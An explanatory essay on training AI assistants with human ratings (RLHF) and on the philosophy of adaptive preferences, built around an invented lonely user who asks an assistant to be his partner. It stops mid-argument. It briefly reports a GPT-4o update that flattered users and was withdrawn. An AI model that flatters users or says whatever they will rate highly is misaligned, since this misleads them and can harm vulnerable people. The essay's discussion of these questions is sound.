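# Adaptive Preferences and Training AI Assistants on What Lonely Users Ask For

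## How assistants learn from ratings, and what wellbeing might be

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. People use them for office work, homework and code, and some also use them for company. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, lists friendship and partnership among the things people now look for in an assistant.

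Developers train AI assistants partly on ratings. People choose which of two replies they prefer, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce replies like the ones they chose. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Using RLHF to make an assistant good for its users assumes that the replies people rate highly generally benefit them. This assumption is easy to accept when someone asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet formula, but harder when a lonely person rates highly an assistant that acts as a romantic partner, because the loneliness may be what made the reply attractive. Philosophers use the term adaptive preference for a wish shaped by the limits of what a person can have, and they disagree about whether satisfying such wishes does people good.

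In an invented case, a man named Daniel has moved to a new city for work, lives alone, and writes to an assistant most nights. One night he asks it to be his partner, and the app shows him two replies to choose between. In reply A, the assistant accepts and promises always to be there. In reply B, it responds warmly and asks about a colleague he mentioned. Daniel rates A higher.

### From a rating to a trained assistant

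A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers therefore teach it to answer by showing it many questions with good answers. But good examples are expensive, and qualities such as tone or tact have no single correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on such comparisons.

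Learning from ratings begins with comparisons, in which a rater sees a message and two replies and picks one. The rater may be a paid labeller or, like Daniel, an ordinary user in the middle of a conversation. Many apps also collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single replies. Lambert stresses that the chosen reply need not be correct, or even good; the rater only has to prefer it to the other one. Daniel's choice shows that he liked one reply more than the other, but not how he would rank either against an evening with a friend, because that wasn't one of his options.

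Next the developer fits a preference model, which predicts such choices. The usual recipe is to take a language model, remove its final layer and attach a new one that outputs a single number, the score r, for any reply to any message. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If 80% of raters choose A, the formula implies a score gap of ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39. At 95%, the gap is about 2.94. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores does not change it. A reply that scores 3 is therefore good or bad only compared with other replies to the same message, and its score does not measure satisfaction, let alone benefit.

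The developer finds the scores by adjusting the preference model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss equal to −ln of the probability that the model gave to the reply the rater chose. If the model scores A 1.39 higher than B, a rater who picks A adds a loss of 0.22, and a rater who picks B adds 1.61. Lowering the average loss over many thousands of comparisons brings the predicted shares closer to the real ones.

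The model uses one set of scores for everyone, and its formula treats disagreement between raters as chance. An 80–20 split in favour of A could mean that every rater prefers A four times in five, or that four fifths of raters always prefer A and the rest never do. Lambert warns that a preference model can average over differences between users without resolving them. Because the score depends on the message as well as the reply, what the model learns about messages like Daniel's depends on who rated the replies to them. If lonely people rated most of those replies, the model will have learned their taste, but if paid labellers did, it will have learned what strangers think a man in Daniel's position should hear.

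Last comes the training of the assistant itself. It writes replies to a large stock of messages, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average score of the replies − β × KL(assistant ‖ starting model)

The second term penalizes the assistant for drifting from the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the assistant gives every reply the same probability as the starting model did, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the preference model only approximates human judgement. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the assistant can move far from the starting model and exploit the preference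 model's mistakes, getting high scores for replies that are no better.

In Daniel's case, the strength of the penalty, β, determines how far training shifts the assistant toward A. At the optimum of this objective, the odds of A against B equal the starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). Suppose the starting model gave A once for every nine times it gave B, and the score gap is 1.39. With β at 1, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, so the assistant gives A in about 31% of the cases where it gives either A or B. With β at 0.5 the share is 64%, and at 0.25 it is 97%. Real training only approximates the optimum, but the odds shift toward A for any β. The penalty guards against errors in predicting ratings. If the ratings themselves favor replies that are worse for Daniel, the penalty only limits how far the assistant follows them, and it limits improvements in the same way.

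The time span is also short. Lambert notes that in the standard set-up, one message and one reply make up a complete episode, and the reply has no influence on the next message. But Daniel will be back tomorrow night, perhaps partly because of what he read tonight. Developers can model longer exchanges, but raters aren't asked how the following month went, and Sharma and colleagues observe that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

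### Ratings alongside written principles

RLHF on human ratings was once the central part of turning a language model into an assistant, but it is now one of several. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and use AI models as judges. An early example of AI judging is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a set of principles. A model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and a model also picks which of two replies fits a principle better. These choices then train a preference model, as human choices would. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a machine-made one costs less than a cent. More recently, developers have used rubrics, which are checklists written for a particular request, and a model marks the reply against each item.

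Companies also publish long documents on how their assistants should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, but these have not replaced ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses a GPT-4o update that flattered users and that the company withdrew within days. It lists what OpenAI's reward signals cover: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the assistant behaves.

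Ratings can also affect how a model interprets its principles. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an earlier notice about the same update, OpenAI starts from the principles in its Model Spec and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach its models how to apply them. This makes sense because principles are general. An instruction to care about the user doesn't specify whether A or B is the caring reply, so a person or a model has to judge. If users' ratings decide, Daniel's preference for A shapes the interpretation of the principle that might have checked it.

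Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while machine-made data have little noise and more bias. This is plausible as a claim about measuring what people prefer. The dispute about lonely users is whether their ratings are also an unbiased measure of how well their lives go.

### Loneliness and social isolation

WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections a person wants and those they have, and social isolation as the objective lack of sufficient connections. Either can occur without the other. For example, a student in a crowded dormitory may still be lonely. Daniel's circumstances suggest isolation, and his nightly messages suggest loneliness, though neither is proof.

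WHO estimates that loneliness affects one person in six worldwide, and 17–21% of people aged 13 to 29. The rate is about 24% in low-income countries and about 11% in high-income ones. Causes include living alone, poor health, low income and a lack of places to meet. Lonely people are twice as likely to become depressed.

Loneliness is the gap between the relationships a person wants and the ones they have, so it can shrink in two ways. Daniel might make friends, or he might stop wanting them and become less lonely while remaining just as isolated. A questionnaire that measured only loneliness would show the same improvement in both cases. Whether the two outcomes are equally good for him depends on what wellbeing is.

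### Three theories of wellbeing

In philosophy, a person's wellbeing is what is ultimately good for that person, not just useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral value. If Daniel gives money to charity, for example, that may be morally good without being good for him. Wellbeing is also broader than health or cheerfulness. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of wellbeing into the three kinds that are now standard. How a high rating relates to a user's wellbeing depends on which kind of theory is used.

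Hedonism holds that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration. Daniel's rating is decent evidence that A felt good to read, but it covers only a minute, and hedonism counts every minute of his life. If replies like A leave him content for years, a hedonist has no objection to them, even if there is nobody at the other end of the conversation. If they give him pleasant evenings but make his year more painful overall, the hedonist prefers B.

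A well-known objection to hedonism is based on a hypothetical machine that would give a person enjoyable experiences for the rest of their life. Many people would refuse to plug in, and they conclude that something besides experience matters. They will also doubt that feeling accompanied is as good as having company.

Desire theories hold that a life goes best when it best fulfils the person's desires. A desire is fulfilled only if the thing desired actually happens, whatever the person feels. Ratings seem most authoritative on these theories because they are at least a sign of what someone wants, but they don't show whether the person got it. In Reply A, the assistant promises Daniel that it will always be there. He would give the reply the same rating whether he wants a partner who will always be there or only wants to read those words tonight. The reply fulfils the second desire, but it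 may well not fulfil the first, because the company could alter or retire the model next spring.

He also has other desires, perhaps including some about the people in his new city, and Parfit's formulation counts desires throughout a life. Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if well informed and thinking clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) says that few people believe satisfying just any preference constitutes wellbeing, though several authors defend refined versions of the idea. So even desire theories, which support the use of ratings more than other theories of wellbeing do, usually don't treat unadjusted ratings as a measure of wellbeing.

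Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a philosophical paper on what AI should aim at, gives a typical list that includes health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. On this view, a rating matters only as evidence of what is good for the rater, and it is only as reliable as the rater's ability to judge that. If friendship is on the list and replies like A make friendship less likely, then A is to that extent worse for Daniel, even if he never minds. But autonomy is also on the list, so steering him away from what he asked for is bad for him in one respect. The list alone doesn't settle whether an attachment to an assistant could ever count as a relationship.

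### The problem as an argument

The worry about training on ratings is older than today's assistants. Gabriel distinguished an AI that does what a person's behaviour reveals they prefer from one that does what is good for them, and he gave adaptive preferences as one reason the two can differ. He drew on the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have long lived with misfortune and little hope may more easily accept going without. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the field's dominant practice "preferentist" because it treats an AI system as properly aligned with a person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences. A developer can use RLHF without believing this, since ratings might simply be the most convenient measure available, but then there needs to be evidence that they are a good enough measure for lonely users.

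Applied to Daniel and people like him, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training makes an assistant more likely to give the kinds of reply that people rate highly.
2. Ratings express what people prefer at the time.
3. Deprivation, here mainly the lack of human company, can shape what people prefer.
4. So training may make an assistant more likely to give replies that do not benefit the people who rate them highly.

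The step from 3 to 4 does not follow, because deprivation can cause a preference for something that is good for the person. A starving man wants bread because he is hungry, and bread is what he needs. The argument needs a further premise, that some preferences shaped by deprivation are for things that are not good for the person, and a reason to think that the wish for an artificial partner is one of them. The "may" in the conclusion also makes it weak, since any measure may fail. A developer needs to know how often ratings fail for lonely users, and whether any other measure would fail less.

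Experiments can test Premise 1 by checking whether preference models, and the assistants trained on them, favour replies like A when the user is lonely. Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks, because Daniel may not enjoy what he wants, he may not approve of the wish on reflection, and months of conversation with the assistant may have helped to create it. Assessing Premise 3 requires an account of what makes a preference adaptive, and then evidence on whether lonely people's wishes for intimacy with an AI fit that account.

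The missing premise is partly philosophical and partly empirical. Critics of preference satisfaction would judge a life by what a person is really able to do and be, while studies that follow lonely users over time examine whether AI company leaves them better off. Even if the whole argument succeeds, a developer still has to choose what to train for. The options include ratings given in hindsight, judgements people make after reflection, and direct measures of capability or wellbeing. The developer must also decide when, if ever, an assistant may decline what Daniel asks for.

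## What an adaptive preference is

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster made this story the standard example of an adaptive preference in an essay for Sen and Williams's (1982) collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He was arguing against utilitarians, who judge a social choice by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if somebody then fences off the vine, since he no longer wants the grapes. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he would never get them, so his indifference is a poor justification for the fence.

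Anyone who treats preferences as the measure of what is good for people faces the same difficulty. Philosophers disagree widely about which preferences raise it, partly because some care about how a preference arose and others about how it affects the person's life.

### Elster's account

Elster describes adaptive preference formation as a process in which something like a drive relieves the strain of wanting many things a person cannot have by reducing their wants to fit what is possible. This happens "behind my back", in his phrase, meaning that the person neither decides to want less nor notices the change. Usually the person comes to value the unavailable option less. Often this goes too far, and people end up wanting less than they could actually get.

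The same strain can also lead to what Elster calls character planning, in which a person recognizes their frustration, understands its cause, and deliberately sets about changing their wants, as Stoic and Buddhist philosophers advised. In Elster's example, a man in a less than perfect marriage may dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. Elster associates running down what is unavailable with adaptation and building up what is available with planning, but only as a tendency. He thinks that in general one can tell the two apart only by looking at how the want formed. This makes the distinction hard to apply, because usually nobody, including the man himself, can observe that process.

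Reversibility helps distinguish adaptation from learning. Suppose a farm labourer moves to the city reluctantly and after a year prefers it. He may have found out what city life is like, or he may just have got used to it. If he has adapted, he will soon prefer the country again after returning to the farm, but if he has learned something, going back will not by itself restore his old preference. Elster doesn't treat this as a definition. Addiction can also be hard to reverse, and someone who has learned a little may change their mind by learning more.

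Elster distinguishes adaptation from several similar phenomena. A couple may marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Their wish to stay together led to the restriction, whereas an adaptive preference results from one. Manipulation differs because another person deliberately instils the want. Wishful thinking changes someone's view of the facts but not their values. A man who misses a promotion is thinking wishfully if he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, and adapting if he tells himself that the job was never worth having. People can also do the opposite of adapting and want things because they can't have them. Elster's example is someone who prefers London when in Paris and Paris when in London.

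Since the process is hidden, Elster looks for outward signs of it. If a person wants something, can have it, and knows that they could just as well do without it, then necessity did not shape the want, though something else disreputable may have. A person who still wants many things that are out of reach also gives some evidence that their wants have not generally shrunk to fit. And he tentatively proposes a formal test. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options. Write x P₁ y if the person prefers x to y when S₁ is available, and x P₂ y if they do so when S₂ is. Then there should be no x and y for which

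x P₁ y and y P₂ x

When the options change, a preference may become indifference, or indifference may become a preference, but a ranking should not reverse. If the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries before he gave up on grapes, he should not prefer strawberries afterward. Elster also gives the example of a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once inside, prefers being a guard to being a prisoner and even to being free.

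Both processes fit a person's wants to what is possible, so it remains unclear why the unnoticed one should be worse than the deliberate one. Elster answers that adaptation makes a person's wants less autonomous, but he admits that he can't define autonomy. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) finds three ways of distinguishing adaptation from deliberate character planning in Elster's 1983 book, also called *Sour Grapes*, none of which works. The first is that adaptation is purely causal, but deliberate planning has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the onset of hunger, and nobody thinks that makes wanting dinner suspect. The third is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while preferences about one's own preferences guide character planning. Against this, Colburn uses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband.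 She would rather not wash the dishes, and she wishes that she had no such disobedient desires. If that wish changes what she wants, a preference about her preferences has guided the change, but the wish may itself be an adaptation to the few options open to her.

Colburn repairs Elster's account with the idea of covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only if it is hidden from them. The fox cannot think "I believe these grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and go on believing it for that reason. A Stoic, however, can say "I gave up wanting this because I couldn't have it", and the explanation still holds. Someone who discovers a covert influence may keep the preference, but they need another reason for it. This test is more precise than Elster's because it excludes hunger but still includes the fox's preference. Colburn concedes that it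 depends on his own conception of autonomy, which is deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly.

### Five responses to an unavailable love

Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, defines adaptive preferences much more broadly, as those that people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities. He then distinguishes five psychological changes that writers on the subject tend to treat as one. An invented case can illustrate all five. Mara is in love with Tom, an old friend who is happily married to someone else.

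She may reject the wish on moral grounds. She still wants Tom, but she becomes convinced that wanting a married man is wrong, and she refuses to treat the desire as a reason to act.

She may instead resign herself. After enough disappointments, she concludes that nothing she does will help, which psychologists call learned helplessness, or that her happiness doesn't matter, which Breakey calls learned worthlessness. She still wants to be loved, but she has stopped acting on that desire and is not happy.

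Breakey names Hellenistic adaptation after the Stoics and Epicureans. In this version, Mara finds that longing for Tom only makes her miserable, and she gets over him. She still thinks he is lovable and can see why his wife does too. This kind of adaptation requires her to lose the desire, not just decide against pursuing it. Breakey allows this to happen through anything from a strict regimen to a largely unconscious fading, provided that Mara is aware at some level that her pursuit is failing.

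Breakey uses "sour grapes" in a narrower sense, for cases that involve a false or unsupported belief. Mara, for example, decides that Tom is vain and dull and that no woman could be happy with him, only because she can't have him. That is no evidence about what he is like. Breakey thinks the fox's mistake was forming this kind of belief about the grapes. Merely ceasing to want them would not have been irrational.

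The remaining mechanism is habitual disparagement. Whenever someone mentions Tom, Mara feels scorn and runs through his faults. She still wants him as much as ever, and if he got divorced, her scorn would be gone within the week. Breakey suggests that Elster mostly had this mechanism in mind, because it would explain why the changes Elster describes are negative, excessive and quick to reverse.

None of the five Maras pursues Tom, but the desire is clearly gone only in Hellenistic adaptation. It survives in moral rejection, resignation and disparagement, so a researcher who inferred Mara's preferences from her conduct in those cases would get them wrong.

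Breakey also divides cases differently from Elster, who puts much weight on whether the person shaped the want deliberately. Breakey's Hellenistic adaptation includes both deliberate and half-conscious cases. His examples of cases between the deliberate and the unnoticed include burning old photographs and telling oneself to grow up. He seems right that most recovery from love falls in between, and a definition that requires the person either to plan the change or not to notice it will fit such cases badly.

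### Khader's definition

The philosopher Serene Khader is less interested in the mechanism. Her 2011 book concerns development work with poor and oppressed women, and she wants to know when public institutions should try to help people change their preferences. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls a preference adaptive when it meets three conditions:

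1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that are not conducive to basic flourishing.
3. We believe that the person might change it after scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions.

Flourishing here means living well by a standard that Khader keeps vague and minimal so that people from different cultures can work out the details together. Her view is close to objective list theories of wellbeing.

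Khader's account leaves out Elster's claims that adaptive preferences are irrational and have unconscious causes, as well as the downgrading of options. She drops them because they make deprived people look like defective choosers. She thinks such people often choose reasonably among poor options and usually want much, if not all, of what is good for them. An aid worker who believes a woman's preferences come from a process the woman can't see has an excuse not to listen to her. Khader even avoids saying that bad conditions cause adaptive preferences, because she doesn't want to present the people who hold them as mere victims.

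The reviewer objects that these are moral and practical reasons for what ought to be a factual conclusion. Telling people that their preferences are not autonomous may be disrespectful or useless, but it doesn't follow that the preferences are autonomous. This is a fair criticism of Khader's argument about autonomy, but it weakens her definition less, because an institution deciding whether to act has good reason to care more about harm than about how a preference formed. A drawback of leaving out causation is that someone who took up smoking in a very poor town might meet all three conditions even if they would have taken it up just as readily in a rich one.

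Elster's and Khader's accounts also require different evidence. Applying Elster's means knowing the history of a person's wants, while applying Khader's means having a view about what a decent life requires and predicting what the person would want if their life improved.

Observers can easily get such judgements wrong, and Khader describes three typical mistakes. One is to "psychologize the structural", which means treating a choice as what the person prefers all things considered when they are only making the best of a bad situation. A widow who watches television every evening because the last bus leaves at six may still prefer company.

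Another mistake is to overlook an imposed trade-off. Flourishing has many parts, and circumstances can force a person to give up one to keep another. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because insisting on protection would anger her husband, and she could lose his income and her physical safety. An observer who looks only at the infection risk may conclude that she doesn't value her health or can't stand up for herself. The reviewer finds the example odd, since physical safety might well be the part of flourishing that matters most here, and the woman is choosing the lesser of two immediate evils. Either way, nothing suggests that she has stopped caring about her health.

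Observers may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. A nun in an enclosed order has no partner and sees few people. Someone who assessed her life by counting friends and dates would conclude that she was severely deprived, though she might describe her life as full.

### Three hard cases

A girl wants to play the trumpet, but the school has only a trombone left. She takes it, and three years later she loves the trombone and wouldn't swap. Her preference is adaptive in Breakey's broad sense because it responds to what was available. It is also adaptive in Elster's sense if she would lose interest in the trombone as soon as a trumpet became free. But if she got to know the trombone over those three years and would keep it even after trying a trumpet, she prefers it because of what she learned.

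Elster's formal test gives a worse answer here. The musician preferred the trumpet when she could play either instrument and the trombone when she could play only the trombone. Her ranking flipped, so she fails the test, even if experience alone changed it. The test is therefore useful only after we have ruled out learning. The case is easy for Khader because playing the trombone is compatible with flourishing.

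If the school had only ever owned trombones, the girl might never have wanted a trumpet. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) extends the concept to cases like this, where limited options shape a new preference without displacing an old one. Bruckner argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that which ones are worthy depends on the person's own appraisal of them.

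The second case comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Many children wish they could fly, and nearly all adults have stopped. Breakey reports that Nussbaum considers this an adaptive preference and thinks we are better off for having it. It has most of the features Elster describes: the option is out of reach, people usually lose the wish without deciding to, and it might well return if flying became possible. Yet nothing seems to have gone wrong. Khader's definition explains why, because a life without flying can be a good one. Breakey treats the change as Hellenistic adaptation and adds that human goods must bear some relation to human capacities.

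The third is much more serious. A woman stays with a violent partner because his income feeds her children, and she would leave tomorrow if she could pay the rent elsewhere. On Elster's account her preference is not adaptive. She knows why she stays, and the life she ranks highest, a safe home without him, is not available to her. Elster treats ranking an unavailable option highest as one sign that a person's wants have not adapted. Nussbaum discusses Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who seems to have thought the abuse was bad but simply part of a woman's lot. Breakey classes this as resignation. The woman who stays for the income differs from Vasanti because she has not accepted the abuse as part of her lot.

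Khader's definition is harder to apply. Staying is bad for the woman, her circumstances are bad, and she would change her mind if they improved, so if staying counts as a preference, it seems to meet all three parts of the definition. But Khader's warning about constrained choices suggests that it shouldn't count as one. Khader allows that a choice can be rational and still come from an adaptive preference, and says that in such cases institutions should change only the person's circumstances. The reviewer asks why the preference should then be called adaptive, when there is nothing wrong with it and the problem is the choice the woman faces.

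*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* makes the same point with a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter. The mother knows the marriage is harmful and doesn't think it good, but she can't feed the girl. The paper reserves the term "adaptive preference" for psychological traits that lead people into irrational or uninformed decisions that perpetuate their own oppression. It warns that including forced trade-offs risks doing people an injustice by discounting their testimony about their own situation. That risk is real. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often attribute adaptive attitudes in such a case. It seems better to say that the woman who stays for the income has an ordinary preference for safety and terrible options. The table applies the definitions to the fox and the three hard cases.

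| Case | Breakey's broad definition: a response to circumstances and opportunities | Elster: an unnoticed adjustment to what is out of reach | Khader: harmful, formed in bad conditions, open to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fox who decides the grapes are sour | Yes | Yes | No, unless he is going hungry |
| The would-be trumpeter who comes to love the trombone | Yes | Only if her love of it depends on having no trumpet | No |
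| The adult who no longer wishes to fly | Yes | Yes, if the wish faded unnoticed | No |
| The woman who stays with a violent partner for the income | No, her wants have not changed | No | Disputed: yes if staying is a preference, no if it is only a constrained choice |

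## The capability critique of preference satisfaction, and the replies

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum think that satisfying an adaptive preference often isn't good for the person, and they conclude that preferences are the wrong measure of how people's lives are going. Their alternative, the capability approach, is to judge a life by what the person is really able to do and be. Some critics reply that Sen and Nussbaum misdescribe what deprived people prefer. Others say that they dismiss changed preferences too quickly.

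### Widows, bricks and a list of ten

A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well fed or having friends. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it. In Sen's standard example, a person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the person who fasts could eat. Similarly, a hermit and a man whom nobody invites anywhere may both spend Christmas alone, but only the uninvited man lacks the capability for company.

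Sen argues against relying on what people say they are content with, citing a health survey taken in India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illness than widowers did. Yet Jessica Begon reports in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) that only 2.5% of the widows described their health as ill or indifferent, against 48.5% of the widowers. A government that assigned doctors based on complaints would have favored the men. Sen attributes this gap to the women being used to eating less and feeling worse, and so expecting nothing better. More generally, he thinks someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can score high on desire fulfilment after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies".

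The survey recorded how the widows judged their health, not what they preferred. A woman who calls her health fine because every woman she knows is equally tired might still choose to be stronger. So the figures show that contentment can be a poor guide to health, but they don't on their own support a conclusion about preferences.

Nussbaum tries to take that step with the story of Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not protest. In Nussbaum's telling, she saw no point in getting upset about things that would never change, and she seemed to have no sense that the kiln was wronging her or that she had rights it could violate.

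Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists ten central capabilities that a decent society owes to everyone, whether or not they ask for them: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; a relationship with other species and nature; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings.

Affiliation has two parts. The first is being able to live with and for other people, which includes recognising and caring about them, taking part in many kinds of social life, imagining someone else's situation and feeling compassion for it, and being capable of justice and friendship. Nussbaum adds that protecting this capability means protecting the institutions that sustain such relationships, along with freedom of assembly and political speech. The second part is having the social conditions for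 self-respect, so that others treat a person as a dignified being of equal worth and do not humiliate them. At a minimum, this requires protection against discrimination by race, sex, sexual orientation, religion, caste, ethnicity or national origin. Much of affiliation consists in giving, so someone who received sympathy every night but had nobody to care about would still lack much of it.

In deciding what society owes people, Nussbaum gives no weight to a person's preference for doing without an item on the list if they have grown used to lacking it. She does count an equally habitual preference for having the item. She therefore judges a preference mainly by what it is for, and much less by its history. She defends this with the example of educational videos that an Indian organisation of self-employed women made to show women their options. She argues that people regard the videos as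 progress because they encourage economic independence and self-respect. If the videos had taught women to hide indoors all day, nobody would say they had corrected anyone's preferences, however much awareness they had raised.

The critique can be set out as an argument:

1. Wellbeing is preference satisfaction.
2. Deprived people can prefer what keeps them deprived.
3. Satisfying those preferences does not make them well off.
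4. So wellbeing is not preference satisfaction.

Capability theorists assume the opening claim only to refute it. Anyone who defends the claim must explain why Jayamma's case is not a counterexample.

### Did Jayamma prefer the kiln?

H. E. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, denies that Jayamma preferred her situation. Baber separates preference from desire. A desire, as Nussbaum uses the word, is something a person feels, such as a craving that frustrates them until they satisfy it. To prefer x to y is to be disposed to choose x over y after proper deliberation and with all the relevant information. A person can therefore prefer something they have stopped longing for, or even something they have never heard of. Baber's example is a student who picks Spanish but would have picked Sanskrit if she had known it existed.

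Baber gives Jayamma this ranking, from best to worst:

- a better job, and no frustration
- her present job, and no frustration
- her present job, and frustration

Jayamma's best option wasn't available. By not dwelling on it, she got her second-best option instead of her third, which was the best she could do for herself. Baber gives the same account of the fox, who preferred the grapes all along and jumped for them once he could reach them.

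People's choices depend on their chances of success as well as on how they rank the outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jayamma values a better job at 10, her present one at 3 and losing her job at 0. If she demands promotion, she gets it with probability p and otherwise loses her job. The demand is worth 10p to her on average and keeping quiet is worth 3, so she should make the demand only if p is above 0.3. If she puts p at 0.05, she will keep quiet, even though she much prefers the better job. A woman who liked the work would keep quiet too, and a visitor to the kiln could not tell the two apart by their silence. Baber says that choice reveals preference when a shopper picks a breakfast cereal, because all the boxes are on the shelf and the shopper gets the one they pick. People making decisions about work and marriage rarely have every option available and a guarantee of getting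 the one they choose.

Baber reads Nussbaum's other cases in the same way. Vasanti stayed with a violent husband for years because she expected to be homeless if she left. She left him once she knew that her own family would take her back, which they did, against custom. In Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met badly malnourished women with no reliable clean water, who had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme to raise their awareness. Afterwards they demanded water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum thinks the programme challenged entrenched preferences, but Baber thinks the women learned that improvement was possible. Baber finds it absurd to imagine them saying beforehand that they enjoyed malnutrition.

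She contrasts Vasanti and the women of Andhra Pradesh, who took the better option when they could, with people whose preferences really did change. During a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, hostages grew attached to their captors and did not rush to escape when they had the chance. One begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the captors.

Baber's reading seems better for Vasanti's case. Andhra Pradesh is less clear, because the programme may have persuaded the women as well as informed them. They took up the new options afterwards, which could reflect either a preference they had always had or one the programme gave them. To find out which, somebody would have had to offer them clean water before any persuasion began.

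Baber also revises what a defender of preference satisfaction should claim. Satisfying a preference for x over y makes a person better off than they would have been with y, but it need not make them well off. A woman who prefers a violent home to the street is better off in the home but still badly off. Jayamma's wage satisfies her preference for working over starving, while her preference for a better job goes unsatisfied. On this view, the fact that satisfying such preferences does not make people well off is no objection to preference satisfaction as a measure of what is better and worse for them. Baber can also explain why changing Jayamma's circumstances would be better than changing her attitude. Someone on a diet may have trained herself not to crave Stilton, but she would still be better off if it weren't fattening.

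This defence works, but it makes the usual evidence of preferences unreliable. If a preference is what someone would choose with full information and every option open, then their actual choices and contentment don't reliably show what they prefer, and what they say may not either. In Nigeria, 44% of women said in 2003 that a husband could be justified in beating his wife, and 21% said so in 2013. Baber suspects that many of the women were reporting the local rules rather than their own view, because someone who has never known other rules may not see the difference. Daniel's rating raises the same problem, since a friend was not among his options.

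### When a changed preference is worth satisfying

Other critics accept that deprived people's preferences sometimes change, but deny that this makes it bad to satisfy them. Bruckner considers a preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, however they acquired it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult, free of her parents, she loves the game. She acquired this preference through exploitation, but taking tennis away from her now would be a real loss.

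Breakey thinks people usually have good reason to endorse wanting what they can have. Wanting the unattainable brings anxiety about something outside one's control, and then disappointment. Some wants are unpleasant just to have, like an itch. Unattainable wants also compete with wants a person could satisfy. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus added that such wants make you less free, because anyone who can grant or withhold what you want has power over you. Breakey doesn't think giving them up makes life small, because a Stoic can still strive for difficult things, as long as their happiness depends on the striving and not entirely on success.

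He also makes a point that capability theorists can use. People can lose the wish for a bigger house, but when they are completely powerless they tend to become helpless and unhappy instead of adapting. The limits of adaptation may therefore mark the difference between wants and needs.

Endorsement is a limited safeguard because people reflect with the beliefs and experience they already have. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon imagines a disabled person who has come to believe that university is not for people like them. The belief fits everything else they think about themselves, and they still hold it after examining it. Breakey would answer that only accurate and informed adaptation deserves endorsement. But hardly any preference would pass if reflection required complete information, and this one would pass if it required none. Asking people whether they endorse a preference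 will therefore identify preferences that already make them uneasy, but will often miss those they hold calmly because they have known nothing else.

Research on disability suggests that calm is also a poor sign that something is wrong. Disabled people report welfare no lower than other people's, and sometimes higher. Many refuse cures, and some march in Disability Pride parades. This surprised non-disabled observers so much that researchers called it the disability paradox. One way to resolve the paradox is to say that disabled people have adapted to a tragedy, so their reports do not count.

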